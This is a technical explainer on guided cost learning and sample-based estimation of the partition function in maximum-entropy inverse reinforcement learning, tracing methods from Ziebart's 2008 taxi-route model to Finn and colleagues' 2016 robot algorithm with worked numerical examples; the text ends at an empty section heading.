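# Guided cost learning and sample-based estimation of the partition function in inverse reinforcement learning

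## Background: inferring a cost from demonstrations and estimating its normalizing constant

Guided cost learning is an algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective from observed behaviour. Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced it in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) to teach robots tasks such as placing a plate in a dish rack, using 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. The algorithm fits a cost function, which assigns a number to each motion the robot could make, so that the demonstrated motions have low costs compared with the alternatives. This comparison involves a sum over all possible motions, which nobody can compute for a real arm. The algorithm therefore estimates the sum from samples, and much of the later research on the method concerns the quality of that estimate.

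### Trajectories, policies, costs and demonstrations

At each time step, a robot is in some state and takes some action. In the dish task, the state consisted of the arm's joint angles, the gripper's position and orientation relative to the rack, and the rates of change of all these quantities. An action was a set of motor torques. A trajectory, written τ, is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt. The dynamics determine which state follows each state and action. A policy, or controller, gives the probability of each action in each state. The probability of a trajectory under a policy is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of all the actions and transitions that follow.

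A cost function c assigns a number to each state and action, and the cost of a trajectory, c(τ), is the sum over its steps. Much of the literature uses rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that keeps a given cost low. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which control engineers call inverse optimal control, searches for a cost that would explain a set of demonstrations, which are trajectories recorded from an expert.

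Writing a cost by hand is hard even for modest tasks. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of inserting a peg into a hole using camera images, which already requires a non-trivial reward. When Finn and colleagues wrote a cost for the dish task themselves, the robot moved fast and too aggressively, and it cracked one of the plates during learning. An optimizer can also exploit a badly specified cost in ways its designer never wanted, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Demonstrating the task is often easier, and Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) note in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that even people who cannot program a robot can show it what to do.

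The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which skips the cost and trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each state. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's example routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, but this doesn't help at junctions the expert never visited. A robot that instead infers a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route anywhere in the city. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Finn points out that copying actions involves no reasoning about outcomes, and that an expert with different degrees of freedom may perform actions the learner cannot reproduce. However, inferring a cost requires more computation, because another procedure must then turn the cost into a policy, whereas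 behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised learning.

### Why many costs fit the same demonstrations

A more basic difficulty in IRL is that demonstrations do not determine a unique cost. A cost of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstrations. Doubling a cost leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. So does potential shaping, which adds a state-specific amount to the cost when the robot enters a state and subtracts the same amount when it leaves, so that the changes cancel over a trajectory.

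These ambiguities are harmless if we only want the optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer distinguish them from a more troublesome ambiguity about states that the demonstrations never reached. For example, two costs can agree on everything the expert did but differ in a part of the room the expert never entered. A robot that starts there will behave differently under each cost, and we cannot tell from the data which cost is right.

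Some methods therefore look for the cost that separates the expert from other policies by the widest margin. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over all the costs that fit, but are hard to scale. Guided cost learning belongs to a third family, which models the expert's behavior as probabilistic instead of assuming it is perfect.

### The maximum-entropy model

Suppose that each trajectory has a list of measurable features f(τ), such as its length or its distance from obstacles, and that we want a distribution over trajectories whose average features match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions will do. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most spread-out of them, on the ground that any other choice would build in preferences for which the data give no evidence. To find it, one maximizes the entropy, −∫ p(τ) log p(τ) dτ, subject to the matching constraints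 and to the requirement that the probabilities add to one. With a multiplier θ for each feature and a multiplier λ for the total, the condition for a maximum is

−log p(τ) − 1 − θ·f(τ) − λ = 0.

Solving for p(τ) gives exp(−θ·f(τ)) times a constant. The multipliers turn out to be the weights of a linear cost, c(τ) = θ·f(τ). Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought this model to IRL in 2008. Finn and colleagues keep its exponential form and let c be a neural network with parameters θ:

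p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z,  where Z = ∫ exp(−c(τ)) dτ.

Z is the partition function, the constant that makes the probabilities add to one. It is an integral over all feasible trajectories, which *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) describes as those "consistent with the environment dynamics". This simple form of the model holds only for deterministic dynamics, and random transitions make the model more complicated.

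A world with only three possible trajectories shows how the model behaves. Let their costs be 0, 1 and 2.

| Trajectory | Cost c | exp(−c) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.000 | 0.665 |
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 0.245 |
| C | 2 | 0.135 | 0.090 |
| Sum | | Z = 1.503 | 1.000 |

Each extra unit of cost divides a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.72. The lowest-cost trajectory is the most likely, but higher-cost ones remain possible. This matters because people rarely perform a task perfectly, and a model that gave imperfect trajectories zero probability would rule out most real demonstrations. The model's weakness is that it treats departures from the optimum as random. If a demonstrator takes the same needless detour every time, the fitted cost function will assign the detour a low cost, because the model does not distinguish habits from preferences.

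The model also removes part of the ambiguity. Adding 5 to all three costs still leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(−5) appears in both the numerator and Z. But doubling the costs changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, which describe a more consistent demonstrator. The scale of the cost thus encodes how reliably the expert picks the best option. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that much of the ambiguity about unvisited states remains, especially with a cost as flexible as a neural network.

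### The likelihood and its gradient

To fit the cost, one chooses the parameters θ that make the demonstrations most probable. For N demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_N this is the same as minimizing the average negative log-likelihood. Since −log p(τ) = c(τ) + log Z, the objective is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ c(τᵢ) + log Z.

The first term is the average cost of the demonstrations. It would be useless as an objective on its own, because lowering the cost of everything would always improve it. The second term, log Z, prevents this. If every cost falls by 100, the first term falls by 100 and log Z rises by 100, so their sum stays the same.

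The first term has an easy gradient with respect to θ, the average of ∇c(τᵢ). For the second, the chain rule gives

∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∇ ∫ exp(−c(τ)) dτ = −∫ [exp(−c(τ)) / Z] ∇c(τ) dτ.

The expression in square brackets is p(τ), so the integral is an average over trajectories drawn from the model. Writing E_p for that average,

∇L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇c(τᵢ) − E_p[∇c(τ)].

This is the mean cost gradient on the demonstrations minus the mean cost gradient under the model. Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, so it lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of what the model would produce. The difference is zero when the two means are equal. *Sampling and Monte Carlo Integration* (Gutmann, 2018) gives the same difference between a data term and a model term for unnormalized statistical models in general.

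In the example with three trajectories, the costs themselves can be treated as the parameters. The gradient for each cost is then the trajectory's observed frequency minus its probability under the model. If an expert chose A five times, B four times and C once in ten demonstrations, the gradients are 0.5 − 0.665 = −0.165 for A, 0.4 − 0.245 = 0.155 for B, and 0.1 − 0.090 = 0.010 for C. A descent step of size one changes the costs to 0.165, 0.845 and 1.990, and the probabilities to 0.599, 0.304 and 0.097, which are closer to the observed frequencies. The cost of A rose, even though the expert chose A most often, because A's probability under the model was higher than its observed frequency.

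With three trajectories, all of this is arithmetic, but for a robot the second term is hard to compute because an exact average under the model requires either Z or samples from p. In one of the simulations that Finn and colleagues ran, an arm with seven joints receives new torques 20 times a second. A five-second motion at that rate would involve 700 torque values, and a grid with ten settings for each would have 10⁷⁰⁰ points. Dynamic programming can compute Z exactly in small, discrete problems, but it needs a model of the dynamics. Sampling from p directly is no easier, because it requires finding the policy that is optimal for the current cost (with a bonus for randomness) and finding it again after every change to the cost. Nine years after guided cost learning, *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the partition function as the main computational challenge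 of the approach. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) changes the problem by defining Z as a finite sum over the demonstration and a set of other observed trajectories, much as in the table above, which makes the choice of that set a central difficulty.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution with samples from another. Suppose we cannot sample from p but can sample from some other distribution q whose density we know. For any function h of a trajectory, multiplying and dividing by q(τ) gives

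E_p[h(τ)] = ∫ h(τ) p(τ) dτ = ∫ h(τ) [p(τ) / q(τ)] q(τ) dτ = E_q[h(τ) p(τ) / q(τ)].

Trajectories that q produces too rarely count for more, and those it produces too often count for less. The same step turns the partition function into an average:

Z = ∫ [exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ)] q(τ) dτ = E_q[w(τ)],  with w(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ).

The ratio w is the importance weight. The mean weight of M trajectories drawn from q is an unbiased estimate of Z.

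For the gradient we need an average under p, and p itself contains the unknown Z. The remedy is to estimate the numerator and Z from the same samples and divide:

E_p[h(τ)] ≈ Σⱼ wⱼ h(τⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ.

This estimate, called self-normalized, requires only the cost and the density q, both of which we can evaluate. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, note that it is biased because it is a ratio of two estimates, but that the bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/M. Replacing h with ∇c gives an estimate of the remaining term in the likelihood gradient.

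The method suits robots with unknown dynamics because the samples can come from running a policy on the robot. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, every transition that occurs has probability one, so the density of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action densities along it and can be computed without a model of the dynamics.

If q chooses each of the three earlier trajectories with probability one third, the weights are 3.000 for A, 1.104 for B and 0.406 for C. Their average under q equals Z, which is 1.503. A finite sample only approximates this value. For example, the four draws A, B, B and C give an estimate of 1.403 for Z and a self-normalized estimate of 0.534 for the probability of A, whose true value is 0.665.

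The estimate works only if q covers the target, meaning that q(τ) is above zero wherever exp(−c(τ)) is. Suppose q never produces A and splits its draws evenly between B and C. The estimate then converges to 0.503, the contribution of B and C alone, and drawing more samples does not correct the error. Coverage is necessary but not sufficient for a good estimate. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, says that importance sampling done well can make an intractable problem easy, but warns that it can also produce estimates with infinite variance.

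A common check on a set of weighted samples is the effective sample size. It is meant to give the number of samples drawn directly from the target that would be as precise as the weighted ones. That number is usually impossible to compute, so practitioners use a formula that needs only the weights:

ESS = (Σⱼ wⱼ)² / Σⱼ wⱼ².

The formula gives M if all M weights are equal, and a value close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest. The four draws above have an effective sample size of 2.7. *Inference with finite time series II* (2025), which uses the same formula, calls it a useful heuristic. Elvira and colleagues object that its derivation rests on several approximations that fail even in toy examples. They also object that the result ignores which function is being averaged, although the same samples can estimate one function's average well and another's very badly.

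The formula also does not test coverage. In the three-trajectory example, when trajectories are drawn in exact proportion to q, the effective sample size is 65 per cent of the draws for the uniform sampler but 82 per cent for the sampler that never produces A, even though the latter misses two thirds of Z.

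## 2008 to 2013: computing the partition function exactly, approximately or from fixed samples

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) were the first to use the maximum-entropy model for IRL, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to learn which roads taxi drivers prefer, and they could compute Z exactly because their problem was a road map. The states were more than 300,000 road segments around Pittsburgh, and the 900,000 actions were the transitions at intersections. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, but dynamic programming can sum their contributions to Z without listing them.

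### Exact sums by dynamic programming

Routes that pass through the same junction have the same options from there on. Let Z_s be the sum of exp(−cost) over all ways of continuing from state s to the destination. At the destination nothing remains to be paid, so Z_s = 1. For any other state,

Z_s = Σ_a exp(−c(s, a)) Z_{s′},

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The calculation starts at the destination and works backwards, and the value it reaches at the starting state is the partition function.

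Suppose a driver passes three junctions and at each one takes either a road with cost 0 or a road with cost 1. There are eight routes, and summing exp(−cost) over them gives 2.559. The backward calculation reaches the same total by multiplying by 1 + exp(−1), about 1.368, at each junction, giving 1.368, 1.871 and then 2.559. With 30 junctions there would be over a billion routes, but the backward calculation would need only 30 multiplications.

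The same values give the model's term in the likelihood gradient. The probability of an action is its share of the sum, exp(−c(s, a)) Z_{s′} / Z_s, so the driver in the example takes the lower-cost road with probability 1/1.368, or 0.731. A forward pass starts with probability one at the starting state and moves it through the network according to these probabilities, counting the expected visits to each state. Multiplying each state's features by its expected visits and summing over states gives the expected features under the model.

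Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers for 12 weeks and divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips. They described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles driven on interstates and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips held out of the training data, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4 per cent, and the best competing IRL model gave 77.7 per cent.

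That competing model avoids summing over whole routes by assigning a probability to each action separately, based on the best route available afterwards. As a result, equally good routes can get different probabilities when some roads fork later than others. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first road, the competing model gives those two a probability of 25 per cent each and the third 50 per cent. The maximum-entropy model gives each route one third, because its partition function covers whole routes. The average log probability of the drivers' routes was −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 under the competitor, so the maximum-entropy model makes a typical route almost three times as probable.

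Even on this map, Ziebart and colleagues computed Z by summing over only reasonably good routes, which saved time and excluded most driving in circles. A road map also supplies the dynamics model that the method needs, since turning left at a junction leads to a known street. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues also assumed that the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

A robot arm has no such map, and its states are continuous. Dividing each dimension into bins would produce too many cells to process. For an arm with seven joints, the joint angles and the gripper's position and orientation make 13 numbers, and their rates of change make 13 more. Ten bins for each of these 26 dimensions give 10²⁶ cells. A computer that processed a billion cells a second would need about three billion years for one backward pass.

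### A Gaussian approximation around each demonstration

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, found that the grid was already intractable for a simulated arm with more than two links. Their own method approximates Z with calculus and needs no grid. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the actions determine the whole trajectory. Its cost is then a function c(u) of the action sequence u, a list of d numbers, and Z is an integral over all such lists. Near the demonstrated sequence u, Levine and Koltun replace the cost with its second-order expansion:

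c(ũ) ≈ c(u) + gᵀ(ũ − u) + ½ (ũ − u)ᵀ H (ũ − u).

Here g is the gradient of the total cost with respect to the actions, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. With this replacement exp(−c) has the shape of a Gaussian, whose integral has a known formula. Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation. Dividing exp(−c(u)) by the resulting estimate of Z and taking the logarithm gives

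log p(u) ≈ −½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |H| − (d/2) log 2π.

The first term penalizes costs that slope at the demonstration, since a slope means that a small change of action would have lowered the cost. The second term favours costs that rise steeply on all sides of the demonstration. For example, take a single action u with cost ½k(u − m)², and a demonstration 0.5 away from the minimum m. Leaving out the constant, the log-likelihood is −0.125 for k = 1, 0.193 for k = 4 and −0.614 for k = 16. A steeper cost fits better up to a point, beyond which a demonstration that far from the minimum becomes too improbable.

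For a quadratic cost like this one, the formula is exact. For other costs, it accounts only for the cost near the demonstration, because c(u) has cancelled out. Suppose the cost has a second valley of the same shape elsewhere, three units deeper. The true Z is then about 21 times the estimate, and the model would rarely produce the demonstrated motion, but the second valley does not change the approximate likelihood.

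Levine and Koltun regard this as an advantage when the expert has only optimized locally. Their example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a roundabout route. Exact maximum-entropy IRL has to fit a cost that accounts for the driver avoiding the better route, which may distort the cost. In a navigation task with locally optimal examples, both versions of the new method converged to the correct policy, but the exact method on a grid did not. The disadvantage is that demonstrations that are the best overall provide less information than they could.

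The approximation also scaled much better than the grid. Levine and Koltun tested simulated arms with up to eight links, or 16 state dimensions, and the quality of the learned reward barely declined. In a driving simulator, they learned rewards from human drivers with three different styles. For the aggressive style, the learned reward produced an average speed of 158.1 km/h, compared with the human driver's 158.2. The match was less close for the tailgating style, where the learned reward produced an average of 97.5 km/h, compared with the human driver's 115.3.

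The method is hard to apply to a robot in contact with unfamiliar objects because it needs the gradient g. An early action affects every later state, so computing g requires differentiating through a model of the dynamics. The features must also be differentiable, so the method works poorly with a feature that jumps from 0 to 1, such as "the plate is in the rack".

### Relative entropy IRL

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for a dynamics model by estimating the gradient from sampled trajectories. They start from a baseline distribution Q, which is the distribution of trajectories that some baseline policy would produce. Among all distributions P whose features roughly match the demonstrations, they look for the one closest to Q:

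minimize Σ_τ P(τ) log [P(τ) / Q(τ)]  subject to  |Σ_τ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − f̂ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i.

The quantity to minimize is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when P equals Q. The number f̂ᵢ is the average of feature i in the demonstrations. The tolerance εᵢ allows for the error of an average over a limited number of trajectories. Boularias and colleagues write the solution with rewards, and in terms of costs it is

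P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(−θ·f(τ)) / Z,  with Z = Σ_τ Q(τ) exp(−θ·f(τ)).

This is the maximum-entropy model with an extra factor Q. If Q is uniform, the factor cancels and the two models are identical. Otherwise the baseline changes the model's predictions. The three trajectories from the background section have costs 0, 1 and 2. If the baseline produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the model gives them probabilities of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28, while the maximum-entropy model gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The lowest-cost trajectory is no longer the most likely because the baseline policy seldom produces it.

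To find the weights θ, one minimizes θ·f̂ + log Z + Σᵢ εᵢ|θᵢ|. The first two terms are the negative log-likelihood from the background section, and the tolerances have become a penalty on large weights. The derivative with respect to θᵢ is

f̂ᵢ − E_P[fᵢ] + εᵢ sign(θᵢ),

and the only hard part is the average under P. Boularias and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling from trajectories that some policy π has produced:

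E_P[fᵢ] ≈ Σⱼ vⱼ fᵢ(τⱼ) / Σⱼ vⱼ,  with vⱼ = [U(τⱼ) / π(τⱼ)] exp(−θ·f(τⱼ)).

Here U(τ) and π(τ) are the products of the action probabilities along the trajectory under the baseline policy and the sampling policy, respectively. The trajectory's density under either policy also includes its transition probabilities, but these are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio even when the transitions are random. The method therefore works without a dynamics model.

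The sampling policy π affects only the accuracy of the estimate, unlike the baseline, which is part of the model. Finn and colleagues say the 2011 method samples uniformly. Its racetrack and gridworld experiments did, but the derivation allows any sampling policy, and Boularias and colleagues do not state which one they used for their third experiment, a simulated game of ball-in-a-cup. Finn and colleagues also list the method among those with good results on real robots, although the experiments in the 2011 paper were simulated.

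The gridworld experiment shows why avoiding a transition model can help. The grid had 50 by 50 cells, each move succeeded with probability 0.7, and every trial began in a random cell. A version of maximum-entropy IRL that first estimated the transition probabilities from samples failed to learn that the goal was valuable, because its estimates were too inaccurate. Relative entropy IRL learned a reward close to the true one from ten demonstrations and ten uniformly sampled trajectories. On the racetrack, where the cars always started from the same line and the only unknown was how often a manoeuvre succeeds, both methods came close to the expert's performance.

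In ball-in-a-cup, a player swings a ball on a string and catches it in the cup. Boularias and colleagues recorded 17 human attempts by motion capture, adjusted them to fit their simulator, and used ten as demonstrations. They described the motion with 29 features, such as the distance between ball and cup, and gave each feature a separate weight in each of ten periods of the movement, for a total of 290 weights. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward led to a catch every time. A method that ran reinforcement learning after each change to the reward needed more samples.

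This is good evidence that sampling can find useful weights in a continuous task with complicated dynamics. But the task was easier than it sounds, because one of the features was whether the ball was in the cup, which was also the test of success. The policy search also started from the other seven human movements, slightly altered so that they missed.

### Path integral IRL

Another group of methods drew its samples close to the demonstrations. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, built on a control method from Theodorou, Buchli and Schaal (2010), *A Generalized Path Integral Control Approach to Reinforcement Learning*. The control method applies to systems in which noise enters through the same channels as the controls, and it assumes that the cost of using a control is inversely proportional to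 its noise. Under this assumption, the trajectories of an optimal controller follow the maximum-entropy form exp(−S(τ)) / Z, up to a scaling constant. The path cost S(τ) includes the effort needed to push the system along τ, and computing this effort requires knowing the dynamics.

For Z, Aghasadeghi and Bretl add up exp(−S) over a finite set of K trajectories that includes the demonstrations:

p(τ) = exp(−S(τ)) / Σₖ exp(−S(τₖ)).

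This formula contains no sampling density. It treats the K trajectories as if they were the only ones possible, as in the table in the background section.

In Aghasadeghi and Bretl's experiment, a point mass moved across a plane from one corner to the opposite one. The unknown part of the cost was a weighted sum of six features, and they supplied the rest of the cost. They generated one optimal trajectory as the demonstration and 50 others by running the system with small changes around it. After each fit, they computed the best trajectory for the current cost, added it to the set and fitted again. The candidate trajectories improved under the true cost over the iterations. They call these results preliminary and did not compare the method with any other.

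Because it adds trajectories, this method is a partial exception among those that fix their samples in advance. If the fitted cost is wrongly low somewhere far from the demonstration, the optimizer may find that place, and the next fit will raise the cost there. But each round adds only one trajectory and requires solving a control problem, which sampling was meant to avoid.

Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, applied path integral IRL to robot arms. An arm with many joints can usually reach the same hand position in several ways, for example with the elbow high or low, and they learned a cost for choosing among these ways, a problem called redundancy resolution. They also learned a cost over whole trajectories for a motion planner to use in grasping. Like the Laplace approximation, the method assumes only that the demonstrations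 are locally optimal. They report that it outperformed earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings.

*Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* penalizes the absolute values of the weights (L1 regularization), which sets many of them to exactly zero. A designer can propose a long list of features and let the fit discard the irrelevant ones. The tolerances εᵢ in relative entropy IRL produce the same kind of penalty. Since the cost is a weighted sum of features and the samples stay fixed during the fit, the objective is convex, so an optimizer cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network would lose this guarantee, but the cost could then be learned from raw states without a list of features.

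### The case for dropping the importance weights

Finn and colleagues say that both path integral papers suggested dropping the importance weights. Path integral IRL sums exp(−c) over the samples without dividing by the density q.

One justification is to treat the demonstration as a choice from K known alternatives. If the expert had really chosen this way, the finite sum would be the correct Z, with no density in it. This view fits the aim of explaining why the expert preferred a motion to slight variations of it. Leaving out the density also avoids the very large weights that arise when q is close to zero.

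Path integral control provides a second justification, but only when the samples come from the uncontrolled system, which moves under noise alone. Path integral control assumes a link between noise and control cost that makes the density of such a trajectory proportional to exp(−effort), where effort is the control part of S. Dividing exp(−S) by this density removes the effort and leaves only the cost of the states visited, so there is no need to compute the density. Aghasadeghi and Bretl, however, sampled around the demonstration and kept the effort in S, so this cancellation does not apply to their estimate.

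In relative entropy IRL, if the baseline policy and the sampling policy are the same, the ratio U/π equals one and vⱼ is exp(−θ·f(τⱼ)). Using the unweighted sum with any sampler therefore amounts to fitting a relative entropy model with that sampler as its baseline. This is reasonable if the sampler represents what people would do without the preferences one hopes to learn, but it is a problem if the sampler was only a convenient way to generate trajectories, because the fitted cost then depends on it.

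Suppose the three trajectories have true costs of 0, 1 and 2, the demonstrations follow the maximum-entropy model exactly, and the sampler produces the trajectories with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With importance weights, the fit recovers the true costs. Without them, it gives 0, 2.1 and 3.8. In general, if the weights are omitted, a cost function flexible enough to fit the data exactly will include an extra term, log q(τ), which makes the costs of frequently sampled trajectories too high. A uniform sampler causes no error because log q is constant. A sampler concentrated around the demonstrations makes the costs there too high relative to those farther away, and collecting more samples does not remove the error. Finn and colleagues rejected the shortcut for this reason and tested it in their 2016 experiments.

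### Samples chosen before the cost

Even with the weights restored, the estimate fails if the sampler never produces good trajectories. Suppose a task succeeds only if the robot makes the one right choice out of five at each of ten steps. A uniform sampler succeeds about once in ten million attempts, so the chance that 1,000 samples include even one success is about one in 10,000.

If none of the samples succeeds, the estimated gradient becomes misleading. A feature that equals 1 when the robot reaches its goal is zero in every sample, so the estimate of E_P[fᵢ] is zero whatever the weights are. The demonstrations reach the goal, so f̂ᵢ is positive. If it exceeds the tolerance εᵢ, every descent step lowers the cost of reaching the goal by the same amount, and the weight falls indefinitely. If the samples included successes, the model's expected success rate would rise until it matched the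 demonstrations, and the steps would stop. Without successful samples, the other weights also receive no information about what a successful motion should look like.

Samples near the demonstrations avoid this failure, because some of them will usually succeed. But they provide little information about the cost of motions unlike the expert's. The fit may leave a very low cost on one of those motions, and a robot that later optimizes the learned cost may find it. More varied samples would cover more of these motions, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions most random variations are bad, so few samples would be informative.

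Finn and colleagues note that the ideal sampling distribution q for estimating the partition function Z is proportional to exp(−c), where c is the cost being learned. Every importance weight would then equal Z, and a single sample would be enough. But the cost is unknown at the start and changes with every step of the fit, so a distribution that suits the first cost may rarely produce the trajectories that have low cost under the last one. With a fixed q, drawing more samples gives more trajectories from the region that the designer chose at the beginning, whether or not the low-cost trajectories are there.

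## 2016: the guided cost learning algorithm

Finn and colleagues replaced the fixed sampler with one that adapts as the cost changes. After each cost update, a reinforcement-learning step moves the robot's controller towards motions with low cost under the new function, and the next samples come from that controller. Shkurti calls this adaptive importance sampling in the university lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Part II)*. The method's name refers to the way policy optimization guides the sampling towards regions of low cost.

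### The sampled loss and its gradient

With N demonstrations τᵢ and M background samples τⱼ drawn from a distribution q, the loss is

L(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ c(τᵢ) + log [(1/M) Σⱼ wⱼ],  with wⱼ = exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

This is the negative log-likelihood from the background section, with the mean importance weight in place of Z. The density q(τⱼ) does not depend on θ, because it belongs to the controller that produced the sample. Differentiating the loss therefore gives

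∇L(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ∇c(τᵢ) − Σⱼ w̄ⱼ ∇c(τⱼ),  with w̄ⱼ = wⱼ / Σₖ wₖ.

The second term is the self-normalized estimate of the model's mean cost gradient. In the 2016 paper, Z stands for the partition function in one formula and for the sum of the weights in the next. A reviewer for ICML, which published the paper, pointed out this overlap. The two quantities differ by a factor of about M.

Suppose there are two background samples with costs 1 and 3, and that q gives them equal density. The values of exp(−c) are 0.368 and 0.050, and because the densities cancel, the normalized weights are 0.881 and 0.119. A descent step therefore pushes the first sample's cost up about seven times as strongly as the second's. The model would produce the first sample more often, so its cost most needs correcting if the expert did not behave that way. If q had given the first sample twice the density of the second,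 the first sample's normalized weight would drop to 0.787.

When the cost function is a neural network, backpropagation computes the gradient. A forward pass computes the cost of every time step, and these are summed to give each trajectory's cost, which is then used to calculate the weights. The backward pass starts from a signal of 1/N at the output for each demonstration and −w̄ⱼ for each background sample. With one demonstration and the two samples above, the signals are 1, −0.881 and −0.119. They add up to zero, so raising or lowering all the trajectory costs by the same amount doesn't change the loss.

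Since the cost of a trajectory is a sum over its time steps, every step receives the same signal. Trajectories in Finn and colleagues' experiments had 100 steps, and the signal does not show where a bad attempt went wrong. That information comes from comparing trajectories. States that appear in both the demonstrations and the heavily weighted samples receive opposite signals that largely cancel, while states that appear only in the samples receive negative signals, which raise their cost.

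DI-engine's *Source code for ding.reward_model.guided_cost_reward_model*, part of an open-source reinforcement-learning library, computes the guided cost learning loss in one expression and leaves the gradient to automatic differentiation. But the code simplifies the 2016 method, so testing it does not test the original algorithm. It treats each state-action pair as a sample and weights it using the policy's probability of that action. These weights correct for how likely the policy is to take an action in a given state, but not for how often it reaches that state. The code also sets the probability of every demonstrated action to 1.

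### Learning the cost inside the policy search

Most early IRL methods had an outer loop that adjusted the cost and an inner loop that solved the control problem for each candidate. On a robot with unknown dynamics, a single solution may take many trials. Finn and colleagues turned the loops inside out. Their outer loop is a policy search of the kind one would run anyway to train a robot on a known cost, and the cost update happens inside it. Their Algorithm 1 starts from a random controller or from one fitted to the demonstrations, and then repeats four steps:

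1. Run the current controller and record a few trajectories.
2. Add them to the pool of all background samples collected so far.
3. Update the cost, using the demonstrations and the whole pool.
4. Improve the controller by one step under the updated cost, using the newest trajectories.

In the simulated experiments, each round used five trajectories of five seconds each. The cost update and the controller update both use these trajectories, so learning the cost requires no trials beyond those needed for the policy search. The cost update can also use old samples because the importance weights account for the controllers that produced them, with the average density of all those controllers as the denominator. The controller update relies on the newest trajectories because it depends on how the robot responds near its current behaviour.

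Guided cost learning can save many rounds of trials. If a policy search takes 20 rounds, a method that solved the control problem afresh for each of 50 candidate costs would need 1,000 rounds, whereas guided cost learning could make thousands of small cost updates within 20. However, the sampler always lags somewhat behind the current cost, because the controller takes only one step towards the best behaviour for that cost before the cost changes again. The importance weights can correct for this lag, provided that the samples still cover the low-cost trajectories.

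One ICML reviewer wondered whether interleaving the two updates would lead to local optima. The 2016 paper addresses this with experiments but does not prove that the alternation converges. Another reviewer thought that policy learning looked "forced into the formulation" and asked whether one could simply give the older methods a non-linear cost. The challenge was fair because neural network costs, sampled partition functions and policy search under unknown dynamics all existed already. The published simulations include this comparison, using neural network costs with relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL.

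Algorithm 1 returns a cost and a controller trained on it. A user can therefore run the algorithm on a version of the task missing from the demonstrations, such as pouring into a cup at a new position, and keep the controller even if the cost is of little use elsewhere. Finn and colleagues suggest that samples from the new situation also improve the cost, because the demonstrations cover only a small part of the possible variation and the new attempts help show what separates success from failure.

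Osa and colleagues classify guided cost learning as a model-based method, although they note that it needs only a black-box simulator and no explicit model of the dynamics. The classification makes sense because the policy step builds a rough model from the samples. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds on the same framework and also draws its background samples from the current control policy.

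### Updating the cost in small batches

Step 3 is itself an optimization, which Finn and colleagues present as Algorithm 2. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of the data at each step. This is simplest when the loss is a sum with one term per data point. The log of a mean is not such a sum, because each sample's weight in the gradient depends on all the other samples.

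The two samples with costs 1 and 3 have normalized weights of 0.881 and 0.119 when they form one batch. If each is alone in its batch, its normalized weight is 1 whatever its cost. Averaged over many such batches, the updates would push up both samples' costs equally hard, and the weights would no longer distinguish the two. Larger batches reduce this distortion because each one contains a mixture of low-cost and high-cost trajectories.

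Finn and colleagues found that stochastic gradients worked in practice. Each iteration of Algorithm 2 draws a batch of demonstrations and a batch of background samples, adds the demonstrations to the background batch, estimates the gradient from both batches and updates θ. Adding the demonstrations was necessary when batches were small, because otherwise the loss could fall without limit as the costs of the background samples rose. For comparison, DI-engine by default makes 100 cost updates, with batches of 64, after each round of data collection.

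### Improving the controller from a few trials

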